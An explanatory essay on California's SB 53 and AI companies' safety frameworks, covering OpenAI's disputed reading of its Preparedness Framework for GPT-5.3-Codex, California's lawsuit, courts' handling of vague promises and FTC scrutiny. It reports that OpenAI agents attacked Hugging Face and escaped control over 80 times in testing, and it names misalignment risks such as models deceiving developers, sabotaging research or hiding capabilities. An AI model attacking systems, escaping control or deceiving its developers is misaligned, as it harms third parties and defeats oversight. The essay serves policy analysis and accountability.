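The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, and it depended on a qualifying phrase. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

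The safeguards in question protect against misalignment, in this case a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. OpenAI's table lists each threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards it triggers in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model could get past the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

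The Midas Project read the safeguards column as the rule and the risk column as the reason for it, so high cyber capability was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI read the risk column as a condition for the safeguards. On its reading, a model without long-range autonomy did not pose the risk and so did not need them. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

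The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because everywhere else in the table a model that reaches a threshold triggers everything in the safeguards column. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, told his followers that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 version, expressed some doubt before anything depended on the answer. It reads the table as the Midas Project did, but adds "probably".

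A second passage in the framework leaves the matter unresolved. In the entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any area the company tracks. Read literally, that covers GPT-5.3-Codex however autonomous it is, along with every model OpenAI had already rated High for biology. But the entry is about autonomous models, and the passage supports OpenAI if it is read as a plan for dealing with them.

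Most of the case depends on which reading applies, because OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter reading. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal use.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed, but the company admitted it had no robust tests for this ability. Outside evidence was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

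OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading would have required the safeguards. The two abilities also overlap, since OpenAI rated the model High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate an entire cyberattack.

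It is unclear how SB 53 applies to a reinterpretation of this kind. If OpenAI's note changed what the old text meant, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification, but if the note only explained the text, the law required nothing further. A company that wants to avoid this requirement therefore has a reason to call a change a clarification. Seven months later, OpenAI was still referring readers to the 2025 text.

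The Midas Project's case faces another obstacle. OpenAI now names a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. If that document already had this role in February, violating the Preparedness Framework might not have violated the duty to comply. The attorney general could answer that the statute defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it.

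OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

### From an ambiguous phrase to a lawsuit

OpenAI's reading became harder to rely on in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model able to work on its own for days "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The condition that had excused OpenAI from the safeguards in February now seemed to require them. However, the attack involved newer models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

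Johnston also noticed a phrase that OpenAI could use in its defence. One route to the Critical threshold requires a model to be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. This was the second time in six months that critics had cited a threshold and found that a few words in it left room for argument.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure conditions with robust monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled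 on these allegations yet.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The older laws have some advantages for a prosecutor. The state wants a court order to change how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's remedy for a broken framework is a fine. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so 400 violations would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and courts sometimes count each misled customer as a separate violation.

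Under the older laws, the company's public assurances also matter wherever they appear. Moving a promise out of the SB 53 framework, or adding an exception to it, would not protect OpenAI from a claim that it had described its current testing falsely.

### How courts read qualified words

Courts have two rules about ambiguity that would favour opposite sides in a case like that of GPT-5.3-Codex. In contract disputes, judges can read a term against the party that wrote it when nothing else settles its meaning. This would help OpenAI's critics, because OpenAI alone wrote its framework. But when a government wants to punish someone, the accused can argue that an ambiguous requirement gave no fair warning, and a judge may then choose the narrower reading. If judges take this second approach to safety frameworks, ambiguous wording will protect the company that wrote it.

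Feasibility caveats have more force in a contract than in a voluntary promise. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979), a brewer had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. It cut marketing to save money, and sales collapsed. A federal appeals court ruled that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine but could not simply put its own profits first. Lawyers often treat "best efforts" as stricter than "reasonable efforts", but courts have given the difference less weight. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a case about a failed merger of two pipeline companies, the Delaware Supreme Court held that promises of "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" required a company to take all reasonable steps.

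If judges read safety frameworks this way, a company could no longer decide for itself what "where feasible" means. Suppose Larkspur promises reasonable efforts to build a filter for its speech model and then assigns nobody to the work. Larkspur would lose, because a judge would ask what it had tried. If 20 engineers had worked on the filter for a year and failed, Larkspur would probably win.

Courts call a claim puffery when it is too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on, and they won't hold a company liable for it. A US federal appeals court decided in 2000 that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. In the English case of *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company had offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The company argued that the offer was only a puff, but its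 advertisement also said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges made it pay.

"We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, unlike a specific claim such as "our filter blocks 99 of 100 attempts." Words such as "robust" fall in between, and whether they count as puffery may depend on the surrounding text. A company that calls its monitoring robust and then describes round-the-clock human review has given people something definite to rely on.

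Courts have sometimes given ethical codes the same protection as slogans. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, who had publicly promoted the company's code of conduct, resigned for violating it. In 2017 a federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim, partly because such codes express aspirations and do not guarantee that everyone obeys them. Anthropic, now a listed company, could use this argument if investors sued over a missed safety goal. The argument would be weaker if the company had said a particular safeguard was already working.

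### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without a special law on AI. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

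The FTC has often applied this standard to companies' privacy promises. In 2014 Snapchat settled an FTC case over its claim that messages disappeared, when recipients had simple ways to keep them. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order about future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order, as Facebook did before agreeing to pay $5 billion in 2019.

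The FTC also looks at the overall impression a company gives, so a misleading headline may still count as deceptive even if the small print contains an exception. This would matter for a policy like Anthropic's 2024 one, which opens with a firm sentence and puts its competitor clause in a footnote. Anthropic could reply that readers of a long technical policy are specialists who read footnotes. The FTC would also have to show that the commitment mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have never opened its developer's safety framework. A bank or hospital choosing a supplier is more likely to have done so.

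By October 2026 the FTC was examining Anthropic and OpenAI. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the inquiry as part of a wider increase in official scrutiny of AI companies' security. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Such internal documents could show what a company's staff meant by "adequate" when they wrote it. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company deceived its customers.

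### Would companies promise less?

If a company is liable for what it writes, it may make vaguer promises. Suppose Larkspur promises that its filter will block 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse. If a software fault lowers that to 97, Larkspur has broken its commitment. A rival that promised "appropriate safeguards" and blocks only 70 may not have broken its own, although its model is far easier to misuse. A lawyer who saw both cases would advise Larkspur to use the rival's wording next time.

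The SB 53 fine alone is too small to explain much of the qualifying language. If Larkspur thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $100,000, less than a large developer might earn in a few minutes of a successful launch. A larger worry is that prosecutors, investors and customers could quote an exact promise in a much more expensive lawsuit.

The two companies with the best-known frameworks have both written a separate document for legal purposes. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it withdrew its commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 would not have prevented the change in either document, because the law requires only that a company publish its reasons,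 which Anthropic did at once.

OpenAI's two documents differ in ways that partly support the worry.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Not a tracked risk | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
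| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Lists the safeguards required, including those against misalignment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No separate duty to halt; development may continue if the remaining risk is "acceptable" |

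The legal document covers more kinds of harm but is less specific about what OpenAI will do about them. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and to consult outside experts "as available and appropriate". We would expect this if lawyers had moved the firmest duties to the text with the least legal force.

Companies may also have more innocent reasons to keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal documents. OpenAI says it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate because its practices sometimes go beyond the law and because it uses different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company can also use one legal document for both California and the EU. And a company that could be sued over every experiment in its voluntary policy might stop experimenting, so the separation may preserve some promises that companies would otherwise drop. Anthropic's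 and OpenAI's voluntary policies are still partly covered by the law, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

A law can reduce the reward for vagueness by specifying the minimum that a company's commitments must contain. SB 53 does this weakly, since a company must address ten subjects but may do so in general terms. The EU code goes further by calling for measurable tiers, and OpenAI's legal document contains tiers for cyberattacks and weapons and a promise to add safety margins. Lawmakers could go further and require every company to block a stated share of misuse attempts. Larkspur would then gain nothing by promising less than the minimum, though it would still have a reason not to promise more.

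Outside audits could help with standards that lawmakers cannot put into numbers, but SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties. As with the September 2026 accord, an audit would achieve little unless the auditor could judge whether the safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed its own text.

OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI was already paying for such measures after the Hugging Face attack, so a legal requirement would impose the same costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that this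 could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but also thought the safeguards might be necessary.
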